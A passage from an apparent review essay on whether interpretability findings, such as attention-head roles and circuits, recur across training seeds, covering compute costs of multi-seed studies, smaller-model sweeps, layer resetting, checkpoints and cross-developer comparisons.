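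Monitoring methods have the same problem whenever a developer retrains a model. If a monitor reads one feature, the developer has to find that feature again by its signature. This works only if the role has recurred, so the method also needs a way to detect when it has not.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that a science of AI has to explain why training produces a mechanism, not just describe the finished model. They note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. In their view, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, because the neurons that take part in a mechanism vary even when the broader mechanism is consistent. This is right for claims about a training recipe, but an engineer who wants to edit that particular model needs the neuron's index.

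Comparing seeds means treating details specific to one seed as noise, and their paper acknowledges that this is a choice researchers should make deliberately. An auditor can reasonably choose otherwise, because a dangerous mechanism that arises in one run out of 100 still matters if the model from that run is the one in use.

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that safety teams often cannot wait for a theory before fixing a problem. They object to relying on such fixes alone, because the fixes do not show how to prevent the next failure. To design a training procedure that reliably produces a desired property, researchers need to know which properties are stable enough to aim for, and they cannot learn this from a single run.

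### Models that developers train only once

The strongest practical objection to requiring many runs is the computing time they need. Each MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's specialised chips, so 59 runs would take about 102,000 hours, for a model that is tiny by current standards. Nobody will retrain a leading commercial model 59 times to study its attention heads. Trott agrees that most models lack alternative seeds and even public checkpoints, but points out that generalisation is still important even if this makes it hard to study.

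Smaller models trained by the same recipe are the most direct substitute. Researchers can run a full sweep on them, but need a separate argument about size to extend the result to the large model. On one mixture in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B split into two clusters, while the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B all performed at around the guessing level or better. A sweep of small models can therefore overstate how much large ones vary. Small models can also lack an ability entirely. In the same study, one-layer networks never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data, while some deeper ones did. Sweeps at several sizes would at least show whether a role becomes more common as models grow.

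Resetting some layers of a trained model and training it again, as Zhao and colleagues did, also takes little compute. This tests whether the reset layers develop the same roles again, given what the other layers have already learned. The other layers start from the same weights every time, so the test provides little evidence about whether their roles would recur.

Checkpoints from one run can replace extra seeds for some purposes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with about a billion weights each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between seeds, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore tell from one run which benchmarks are likely to be noisy. But training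 continues from the weights at each checkpoint, so a head that keeps its role from one checkpoint to the next is no evidence that the role would form again in a new run.

Models from other developers have different starting weights, and often different data and architectures. Finding a role in several of them is good evidence that it does not depend on one seed or one training setup. Failing to find it is harder to interpret, because any of those differences could be responsible. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample, since developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. Many also share web text in their training data, so ten models from ten companies may amount to fewer than ten independent tests.
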